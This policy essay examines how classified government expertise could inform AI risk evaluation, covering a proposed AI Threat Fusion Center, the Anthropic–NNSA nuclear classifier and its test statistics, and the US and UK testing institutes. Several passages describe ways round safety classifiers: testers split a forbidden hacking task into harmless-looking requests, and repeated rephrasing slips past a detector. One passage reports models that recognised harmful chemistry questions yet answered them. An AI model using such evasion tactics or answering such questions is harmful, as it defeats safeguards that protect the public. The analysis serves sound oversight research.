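Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks that information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) can't pass classified threat knowledge to AI developers and civilian evaluators because they deal with incidents and vulnerabilities. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and developers would already know each other and the facts. She made the proposal in July, two weeks after Anthropic restored the models that the government had forced it to withdraw in June. She called that episode a "pickup game" in which the government and Anthropic made up the rules as they went along.

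Agencies and companies would share classified information with each other through the center. Agencies would provide intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI. Companies would provide patterns of suspicious use, dangerous prompts and the model's responses, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign states are targeting them. Companies would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users. The center's staff would combine the information from both groups, write risk assessments, and run classified evaluations of frontier models. They would also advise whether research that could help attackers is safe to publish.

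A core of cleared experts would do most of this work, since Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and limited to US citizens. Other company employees would get one-time access to particular secrets, or tear-line versions. She does not think it is realistic or appropriate to share the most sensitive material widely within AI companies. Staff could rotate in, as reservists do, and the companies could share the cost. Government and company representatives would govern the center together.

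For cyber assessments, the classified evaluations are the most promising part of the proposal. An evaluator inside the center could put a secret technique into a simulated network, run a model against it and discuss the result with a cleared engineer from the company. The engineer would learn more than from a laboratory's yes or no, because they would also see the test.

Hersman, however, would start with biology and give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She argues that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that organizations for sharing information about them are better developed, "at least at the unclassified level." That qualification matters because unclassified exchanges, which have always been the easy part, do not supply attackers' real baselines or the techniques that defenders miss. Her argument shows that information sharing is less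 developed for biology than for hacking, but it does not address the lack of classified sharing about hacking.

A center designed for biological and nuclear secrets might also suit hacking badly, because knowledge of how a hacking unit evades detection may be out of date within a year. Facts about weapon design can stay dangerous for decades, so the people who guard them can move slowly. Hersman asks for rules that lower the classification of material over time, but for hacking those rules would have to work within months.

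The electricity industry has a smaller center similar to hers, the Energy Threat Analysis Center. The Department of Energy leads it, and utilities and agencies meet there regularly in classified and unclassified settings. Ball says that its members have worked together on threats from the war in Ukraine and on flaws in industrial equipment, and that the companies explain to intelligence analysts how the industry works. The center was still a pilot when he testified in December 2025, and he asked Congress to authorize it.

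### Barriers around shared data

Hersman expects companies to hesitate to give the government damaging information, so she proposes firewalls to prevent officials from using shared data to punish a company through regulation or law enforcement. The center would not be responsible for collecting foreign intelligence or for domestic policing. She offers the National Counterterrorism Center as a model for the legal powers and oversight the center would need.

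Congress established that center in law in 2004, after the September 11 attacks had shown how badly agencies combined what they knew. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work there, mostly with information those agencies collected. It has a legal basis, secure buildings and access to classified information, all of which a center for AI would need. Companies are not members and have no vote in running it, so it does not provide a model for the shared governance in Hersman's plan.

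The center's history also shows that limits on data can be loosened. At first, it had 180 days to discard records about Americans with no apparent link to terrorism. In 2012 the attorney general approved guidelines that let it keep such records for up to five years, although Congress had not changed the law. An AI company would have to expect that a future administration might loosen a rule about test results in the same way.

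Hersman's barrier against intelligence collection would apply only to the center itself. She also wants agencies to use what companies report to detect patterns and respond to misuse. If a company reports that a group of accounts is planning an attack on a port, the NSA will want to find out who is behind them, and most people would want it to. The company's data would then be guiding the NSA's spying even though the center had collected nothing. Analysts on loan from the NSA would also take what they know about unrepaired flaws back to the agency when they return.

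Withholding logs that identify users protects those users, but it works against the purpose of the exchange. CRISP's analysts can match a utility's traffic to classified threat information because the traffic records contain addresses. If an AI company removes the addresses and account details, there may be nothing left to match. As a compromise, the two sides could compare scrambled lists of addresses, using a method that reveals only the entries they have in common.

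The barrier against punishment would be the hardest part to maintain. Suppose the center finds that an unreleased model can carry out a classified attack on a power grid. The Commerce Department learns of this through its seat on the governing board, orders its own test, gets the same result and restricts the model. A rule against using the center's data would not have stopped the department, because it relied on its own test results.

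Many people would say the department was right. If a barrier kept officials from using knowledge of an imminent danger, they would abandon it in the first emergency, and probably should. So the barrier needs an exception, and whoever decides what counts as an emergency decides when the barrier applies. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about that kind of question. Anthropic said a narrow way around its safeguards had triggered the withdrawal, and the government acted anyway.

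Congress could strengthen the barriers by putting the exception in a statute, naming the official who may invoke it, and requiring that official to notify the company and an inspector general in writing. It could also let a company sue if officials broke the rule. Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security does not allow such suits. Congress could also keep people who license or restrict AI models off the center's board. These measures would not stop an official from acting on a hint, but they would create a record that a court could examine.

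Companies would also have to trust the barrier. The E-ISAC has a code of conduct and a separate staff, but some utilities apparently still withhold information because NERC owns it. AI developers may have similar doubts after seeing the government designate Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over contract terms. A developer that distrusts the center can protect itself by sending test results only after it has released the model, when the results can no longer improve the test.

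## A nuclear-risk classifier built with government weapons experts

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) finished a much smaller project than a fusion center, which would keep agencies and companies exchanging secrets for years. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, to detect people who ask Claude for help with nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts are allowed to tell almost nobody what they know about weapons design, yet Anthropic runs the classifier on its ordinary commercial service. The project has nothing to do with hacking, but it is an unusually well documented case of an agency's secret expertise being used to build a working safeguard.

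### From secret tests to a shared list

The work began in April 2024 with red-teaming, in which NNSA staff tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top secret computing environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used before. The questions were secret as well as the answers, because an expert who asks about a particular step reveals that it matters. Anthropic evidently learned some of the results, since it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations, but it did not publish them.

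After a year of such testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it said NNSA had written the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could receive, but did not name the level. The list was probably unclassified, because Anthropic could hardly have built a commercial program from a classified document. NNSA kept its design knowledge secret and could also withhold its reason for including each indicator. For example, an indicator might be a combination of two innocent-looking topics, which Anthropic could search for without knowing why the combination is suspicious.

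Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. They needed conversations to test it on, but using real ones would have exposed customers' private messages to a government agency. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300. Both sides could read them all because they contained no classified information or customer messages.

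In the last step, Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether each prompt was labeled correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. Each correction passed on a little more expertise. For example, if NNSA objects that a prompt Anthropic considered harmless is dangerous, Anthropic learns something about weapons. A company that chose its prompts cleverly could learn more than the agency intended, as a developer could by asking a laboratory yes-or-no questions.

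Everybody on Anthropic's team could work with the indicators, so the arrangement avoids the main problem with cleared employees.

### What the test figures mean

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2 percent, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) carries a correction because it first described the 5.2 percent as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged.

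Anthropic did not publish how many prompts were harmless, but its percentages imply an answer. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall accuracy depends on how many of the prompts were harmful:

overall accuracy = 1 − (0.052 × harmful share)

For an accuracy of 0.962, the share of harmful prompts in the test must be 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73 percent. A test of 300 prompts would then contain about 220 harmful and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

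Seeing no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance that n harmless prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Harmless prompts tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | False flags that this rate would produce in a million harmless conversations |
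|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, the classifier could still raise up to 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations, though the true rate may be far lower. The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, so the million should include only harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, which most people who use Claude never discuss.

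False alarms matter because real attempts are rare. Suppose that ten in a million nuclear conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also flag 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in a thousand would be real. At a rate of 0.01 percent, roughly one flag in twelve would be real.

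Showing that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01 percent would require testing 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Anthropic could easily generate that many, but an NNSA expert would need 500 hours to check them if each one took a minute. The experts' time therefore limits how much such a test can show.

The detection rate is also uncertain because the test used about 220 harmful prompts. The classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent. At 5.2 percent, somebody who rephrased a question ten times would have about a 41 percent chance of getting at least one version past it, if the attempts were independent. By then the account would probably have several flags, which Anthropic could notice.

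Repeated testing may also have inflated the results. Axios reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier, and Anthropic did not say whether it set some aside for the final test. A classifier usually does better on examples that its developers have already used to improve it.

### Early use and the dispute with the government

Anthropic first ran the classifier as an experiment on a share of Claude's traffic, and it soon raised false alarms. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The artificial prompts had apparently included nothing similar.

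The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who were testing Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This is useful evidence because they had not written the prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not publish how many prompts the red teamers sent, how many conversations the classifier flagged in use, or what share of the flags were correct.

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt it. President Trump later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products amid a dispute over military uses of Claude. A week after the order, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology.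 Neither side appears to have announced what happened to the partnership. Anthropic listed the classifier among past projects when it described a later agreement with the department, so the joint work may have ended for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

The classifier could keep working if Anthropic and NNSA stopped working together, because it runs on Anthropic's computers and NNSA can't easily take back a list that the company has already built into a program. But Anthropic would lose the experts who checked its labels. NNSA never had much authority over the company in this project. It decided which signs were worrying, but Anthropic chose how much traffic to monitor and what to do when the classifier flagged a conversation.

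### Whether outsiders can check it

Outsiders can't check a safeguard built on secret judgments. NNSA wrote the indicators and then judged whether the classifier had applied them correctly. A good score therefore shows that Anthropic understood NNSA's view of what is dangerous, but not whether that view is right. If the list of indicators omits a route to a weapon or treats ordinary physics as suspicious, an independent physicist has no way to find out.

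Publishing the indicators would teach people how to avoid them, which is a good reason to keep the list secret but doesn't show that the list is sound. Outsiders can test a classifier by sending it prompts if it blocks conversations, because they see the refusal, but if it only alerts the company, they see no result. A better reason for confidence is that NNSA had no product to sell and good reason to look for mistakes. Other developers could also build classifiers from the same indicators and compare results, which might reveal errors in Anthropic's program, though not in the list.

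Anthropic could answer part of the objection without revealing any indicator by publishing how many conversations the classifier flagged and how many of those its reviewers judged harmful. Researchers do examine the evidence Anthropic publishes in its system cards, which are technical reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable one of these reports is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has long sections on biological and chemical risks and on hacking, but none on nuclear weapons.

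### Nuclear secrets and hacking secrets

The Atomic Energy Act gives the US government unusual control over nuclear knowledge. Under the act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment somebody writes it down, even if that person has never worked for the government. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

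No comparable law covers hacking. Security researchers publish new techniques and teach them at conferences, so a developer can build a hacking classifier mostly from public knowledge. In Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all conversations and passes on any that seem related to hacking. A second AI model then helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden conversations, altered versions that imitate known ways around safeguards, and attacks invented by automated red teamers. Anthropic did not mention a list from any agency.

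An agency may not know more about hacking than the developer does. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, a claim he attributed to the head of the NSA. NNSA tested whether Claude could reveal what the experts already knew, whereas in Warner's account, officials learned about weaknesses in their own systems from Anthropic's model.

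Nuclear secrets also stay useful much longer than hacking secrets. A list of nuclear indicators from 2025 should still work in 2035, although people may find new ways to disguise their questions.

The hardest difference to handle is that in cybersecurity, defenders and attackers ask the same questions. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for a working bomb design, but security staff look for ways into their own networks every day. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Their aim was defense, but a classifier given only the commands might reasonably label them as a real attack on a city's water supply.

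Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but its safeguards block searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. The distinction is imperfect, because anybody can download the source code of an open-source program, and a hospital may want to examine a device whose maker never released its code. Anthropic admits that its safeguards block some harmless work, and it plans to let vetted security specialists use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions.

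Attackers can also divide a forbidden task into permitted ones. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible successes. According to Anthropic, in ten of them the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as asking for a fix and a way to check that it worked. The testers never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. A secret list of dangerous topics would be little help against this method, because each request is acceptable on its own.

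Blocking too much also does harm. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, more than 100 security experts and executives warned that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous. They said the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Attackers and defenders blocked by a classifier can both switch to another model, but a defender may need an employer's permission.

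### What a cyber list could contain

Despite these differences, an agency could improve a cyber assessment by helping to build a classifier. On most of Anthropic's services, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when the safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.1. The safeguards reacted consistently to all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. An agency that knew of an attack the safeguards would miss could show that this conclusion was wrong.

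An agency could also share a list of hacking tasks, weighted by how much each would help the attackers it worries about most. It would not have to tell the developer where the weights came from. In this invented example, two models attempt three tasks.

| Task | Agency's weight | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a convincing phishing email | 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Get from an office network to the pump controls | 3 | 40% | 40% |
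| Stay undetected for a month | 6 | 10% | 60% |
| **Unweighted average** | | **47%** | **43%** |
| **Weighted average** | | **27%** | **51%** |

Model A looks slightly more dangerous than Model B before the developer applies the weights, but Model B looks almost twice as dangerous afterward. The weights reveal little, since it is well known that spies try to stay hidden. A high weight for one brand of monitoring software would reveal much more. The developer could see all three tasks, run them on its own computers and challenge a weight that seemed wrong.

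The agency could add a threshold, such as a weighted score of 40 percent, above which it thinks a model would help a capable state group. It could base the threshold on secret knowledge and reveal only the number. The developer would then know that Model B needs stronger safeguards, but it couldn't check the threshold, just as it couldn't check a laboratory's yes-or-no answer. A civilian institute that borrows agency experts could help set the threshold, whereas the NSA's classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 keeps this kind of judgment inside a security agency.

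The closest equivalent to NNSA's indicators would be signs of a state operation, such as an account that studies one water company's employees for weeks without trying to make money. The developer could write artificial sessions, some imitating spies and some imitating hired security testers, and the agency's analysts could check the labels.

Hacking sessions would take much longer to check than nuclear prompts, because one session may contain hundreds of commands. If an analyst needed an hour for each, checking 80 harmless sessions would take two working weeks, and even if the classifier flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as nearly 4 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 sessions with no false alarms, or about a year and a half of one analyst's time, and the hackers would probably have changed their tools by then.

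Warning signs based on hackers' goals should last longer than those based on their tools. A military unit ordered to break into power companies can change its software in a week, but it has to keep targeting those companies. A classifier would also flag the security testers the companies hire, because they have the same targets, but the testers can prove who they are and apply for vetted access.

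## Civilian institutes that draw on agency experts

In the nuclear project, one agency supplied the knowledge and also graded the result. For other kinds of risk, the United States and Britain have tried to divide those jobs, with security agencies contributing knowledge and a civilian body judging the results. In the United States, CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models with help from experts on loan from security agencies. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests models and works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

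A civilian institute inside government can also receive classified information more easily than a company can. CAISI's tests clearly serve a governmental function, as the need-to-know rule requires. CAISI avoids the contractor vetting that Anthropic went through, although its staff still need clearances and an approved room to read the material in.

### What the American taskforce lends

CAISI borrows agency experts through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the taskforce on November 20, 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members and says that each will lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources, but does not specify who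 will lend what. Their ordinary work suggests what each might contribute.

| Founding member | What it could add to a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, including its chief AI office and the NSA | How foreign hackers work and how long they take |
| Energy Department and ten national laboratories | How power grids and other industrial systems behave under attack |
| Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | What American victims have reported |
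| National Institutes of Health | Very little, since its field is medicine |

The members agreed to develop tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and red-team models. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

Borrowing equipment may matter as much as borrowing experts. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, has a simulated water treatment plant (PNNL, 2024) that an evaluator could turn into a cyber range. CAISI would struggle to pay for one itself.

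A taskforce also has an advantage over a briefing from a single agency because its members can disagree. In the earlier invented example, testers using a model needed 40 hours for one stage of an attack, and the developer would add safeguards at an uplift of 2. Suppose the NSA's expert says real attackers need 50 hours without AI, while a national laboratory engineer who has studied break-ins at utilities says 90. The uplift is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 by the first estimate, which is below the threshold, and 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 by the second, which is above it. CAISI would have to find out why the estimates differ. Perhaps the NSA is describing the best unit it has watched and the laboratory a typical one. A developer briefed only by the NSA would not have known that its estimate was open to question.

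As chair, CAISI can call a meeting, but NIST's announcement mentions no duty to send a particular expert or release a particular report.

### Forty evaluations

CAISI announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

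NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of publication, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This tests ability better, because a model's refusal to write an attack reveals little about whether it could write one.

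The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST does not describe the procedure, but it would probably resemble NNSA's classified tests of Claude. The developer would supply a copy of the model, and officials would run it on computers approved for classified information. An expert could then include a classified technique in a simulated network without sending it to the company. The test records would stay on those computers, and officials would decide what to tell the developer, perhaps a score or a warning, or a fuller account for an employee with a clearance.

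NIST does not say how many of the 40 tests were classified or how many concerned hacking. A developer could therefore have had several CAISI evaluations that used no classified information.

On paper, the developer supplies the model and CAISI conducts the evaluation. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may participate, and the taskforce's members regularly give feedback. Any classified knowledge comes from these outside participants, but CAISI is responsible for the result. In practice, "may participate" could describe an NSA officer who spends an hour reading a test plan, or one who writes the tasks, runs the model and explains the outcome to CAISI. In the second case, CAISI would be putting its name to a judgment that its own staff might be unable to challenge.

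### The British institute and GCHQ

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these need "access to very sensitive knowledge." Under the paper, the institute's findings are advice to ministers and companies. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

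Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the national security community and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are partners, and neither runs the other. GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary and the institute to the science secretary. Britain does not appear to have published anything like the TRAINS membership list, which names a chair and states what each member lends. The institute only lists the NCSC among its government partners.

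Official descriptions of the partnership are vaguer about hacking than about science. A letter from DSIT says that the institute's staff work closely with the defense laboratory to assess what advanced AI can do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses, but of the NCSC it says only that the institute builds on its expertise. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the NCSC and defense scientists work closely with the institute to follow developments, deal with cyber threats and build resilience, all of which an NCSC official could do without seeing a test plan.

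The joint work the two have published is about defense. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces their joint article on how AI can help organizations strengthen their systems, detect intruders and respond to attacks. The NCSC and the institute's parent department also run the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the center's trials of frontier models for defending government networks. It also cites the institute's evaluations as evidence that models are improving, so in that case the knowledge went from the civilian institute to the security officials.

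The AI Security Institute's clearest personal link to GCHQ is its interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly the agency's chief AI officer. The institute also says that some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community. Someone who has worked at GCHQ knows which public assumptions about hackers are naive and can steer colleagues away from them without revealing secrets. A cleared employee at a company can do the same, but Beaumont can do it as head of the institute. He remains bound by the Official Secrets Act, and his career does not prove that any classified fact has been used in a test.

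Much of the AI Security Institute's hacking expertise is probably its own. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its job advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* describes the cyber evaluation team as a mix of security researchers, machine learning researchers and engineers. Such a team does not need GCHQ to teach it how to break into a server, but it might need GCHQ to tell it how long a foreign military unit takes to do so. The institute does not appear to publish how many of its staff have security clearances, at what level, or whether any NCSC officials are on loan to it.

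### What is documented and what is assumed

People who favor these institutes often write as if secret knowledge already flowed into their tests. The public evidence supports less than that.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| A formal link to a security agency | Documented: the NSA is a founding member of TRAINS | Documented: ministers name the NCSC as a partner |
| Agency experts take part in tests | Documented as a possibility, and as regular feedback | Documented for defense scientists, assumed for the NCSC |
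| Tests in classified settings | Documented: the agreements allow them | Assumed, from the government's argument that such tests need sensitive knowledge |
| A secret that changed a hacking test | No known example | No known example |

The last row is hard to interpret because outsiders would see no examples whether or not classified information had changed a test. Neither institute could easily disclose such a change. The AI Security Institute has written that state-backed evaluators have a "unique capability and expertise" to bring national security information into their tests, but that doesn't show they have done so.

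The institutes could disclose whether experts on loan from a security agency made a difference without revealing anything sensitive. For example, an institute could report that two agency officials reviewed the tasks and changed the simulated defenses, and that its conclusion would have been different without them. Foreign hackers would learn almost nothing from this.

### A published evaluation from each

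In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because anybody can download its models.

Outsiders can check much of this, because the hacking tests included CyBench, a public benchmark. Another laboratory can download the same models, run the same challenges and compare scores. But CAISI also used private benchmarks that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Readers can see the scores on these but not the questions, and cannot tell which agencies helped or whether any secret information went into them.

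A private benchmark need not contain secrets. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. (In the fall of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The government chose the subject, and Scale provided much of the capacity to build the test. Experts chose the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot learn the answers.

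Scale ran about 30 advanced models on DualChem. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. Scale did this testing without publishing any of the questions or, apparently, using classified ones. An institute may likewise keep a hacking benchmark private for reasons other than classification.

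The British example is the AI Security Institute's April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for triggering alarms.

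The institute is open about its general method. It describes the kind of tasks it set and how far the model got, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its evaluations. A university could build a similar test but could not repeat this one exactly, because the institute builds its own ranges. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* mentions two custom-built ranges on which the institute tested seven models.

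Readers also cannot tell whether anyone from the NCSC helped design the range, though the absence of defenders suggests that no one did. GCHQ's knowledge of undetected attacks cannot affect a test in which no one is trying to detect anything. The result shows that the model could find its way through a poorly guarded network. An evaluator would need a well-guarded range to learn whether the model could also stay hidden.

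Adding such knowledge would make the next evaluation harder to publish. If an institute reported that its testers needed 40 hours with the model and that the uplift, using a secret baseline, was 1.25, any reader could multiply the two and get 50 hours, the number the agency wanted to protect. The institute would have to withhold one of these figures. Alternatively, it could publish the uplift of 2.5 that it gets from the public baseline of 100 hours, and add that classified evidence points to a lower figure. Readers would then learn that real attackers need fewer than 100 hours, but not how many fewer.

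### When the experts go home

An institute that relies on experts lent by an agency can lose their knowledge at short notice. Suppose an NSA expert spends the spring at CAISI and configures a simulated network whose alarms work about as well as real ones. Model A evades them in 30 percent of its attempts. By the fall, the NSA has recalled the expert, and CAISI tests model B on a network that its own staff configured from public sources. Model B evades the alarms in 60 percent of its attempts. Model B may be better at evading alarms, or the new network's alarms may be easier to evade.

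CAISI could find out by also running A on the new network, or B on the old one. Running A again requires access that the developer may have withdrawn by then. Running B on the old network requires the expert's configuration, which may be on a classified NSA computer. An institute that borrows experts should therefore get permission to keep their tests before the experts leave, even if only cleared staff can run them.

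Lending experts for about two evaluations a month is also a considerable commitment. If each took two weeks of one expert's time, the evaluations would occupy that person all year. People who understand both foreign hackers and AI models are scarce, and the NSA needs them for its own work. It has needed them even more since June 2026, when President Trump ordered a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability and had the NSA's director set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

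Depending on agency experts can also affect what an institute is willing to conclude. If CAISI rejected an NSA expert's estimate in favor of the laboratory engineer's, the NSA could not overrule it, but CAISI's staff would know they would need the NSA's help again with the next model. CAISI could disagree more easily if it had its own cleared experts, because they could read the underlying reports and argue about them.

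### Small budgets and borrowed access

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the $500,000 salary Google DeepMind researchers assumed for a security expert, that would pay for 20 experts and leave nothing for computers. The British institute has £66 million a year and priority access to government computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

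An institute with plenty of in-house hackers can take a short hint from an agency, such as "most real networks would miss this," and build the test itself, while one with only a few needs the agency to send someone to build it. A larger budget for CAISI would therefore reduce how much the NSA needs to lend, and the influence it gains by lending. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

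Both institutes also depend on developers for access. In 2025 they worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. The AI Security Institute said its evaluations had benefited from in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that the companies do not publish. Neither institute can demand such access, so a developer can withhold a model entirely or offer it only a week before release, which leaves time for the standard challenges but not for a visit to a classified room.

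Some people regard voluntary testing as the arrangement's main defect, since the company with the most to hide has the least reason to cooperate. It is also the main attraction for a developer worried about oversight authority, because the institute has no power over a release and so can't share any with an agency that lends it an expert. If a legislature gave either institute the power to compel tests, the agencies' secrets would matter more too, since a company's ability to sell its product might then depend on a figure that only the NSA can check.

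CAISI lacks formal powers, but its findings can still have consequences because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A company that gives CAISI a model without safeguards has to consider who else in the department will read the results.

### Names, directors and the White House

Both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, and both changes narrowed or redirected their remits. In Britain, Kyle said that the institute did not deal with freedom of speech, bias or discrimination, and would concentrate on risks with security implications. He added a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. That brought the institute closer to the security agencies, but the institute, which a Conservative government had created, stayed in the science department under Labour.

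CAISI's leadership has been less stable. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned, leaving the center with no permanent head. NIST's director has been running both NIST and CAISI. An agency that lends experts has reason to be careful with a partner whose leadership changes this often, because agencies share secrets partly on the basis of personal trust, which each new director has to earn again.

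CAISI has also become less open. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still works on methods in public, and on November 24 it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. A public guide is useful even if agencies later supply secret numbers, because critics can find mistakes in a formula without knowing the numbers. But they cannot tell whether CAISI has followed the guide if it no longer publishes results.

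The center may also be leaving the Commerce Department in practice, if not formally. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

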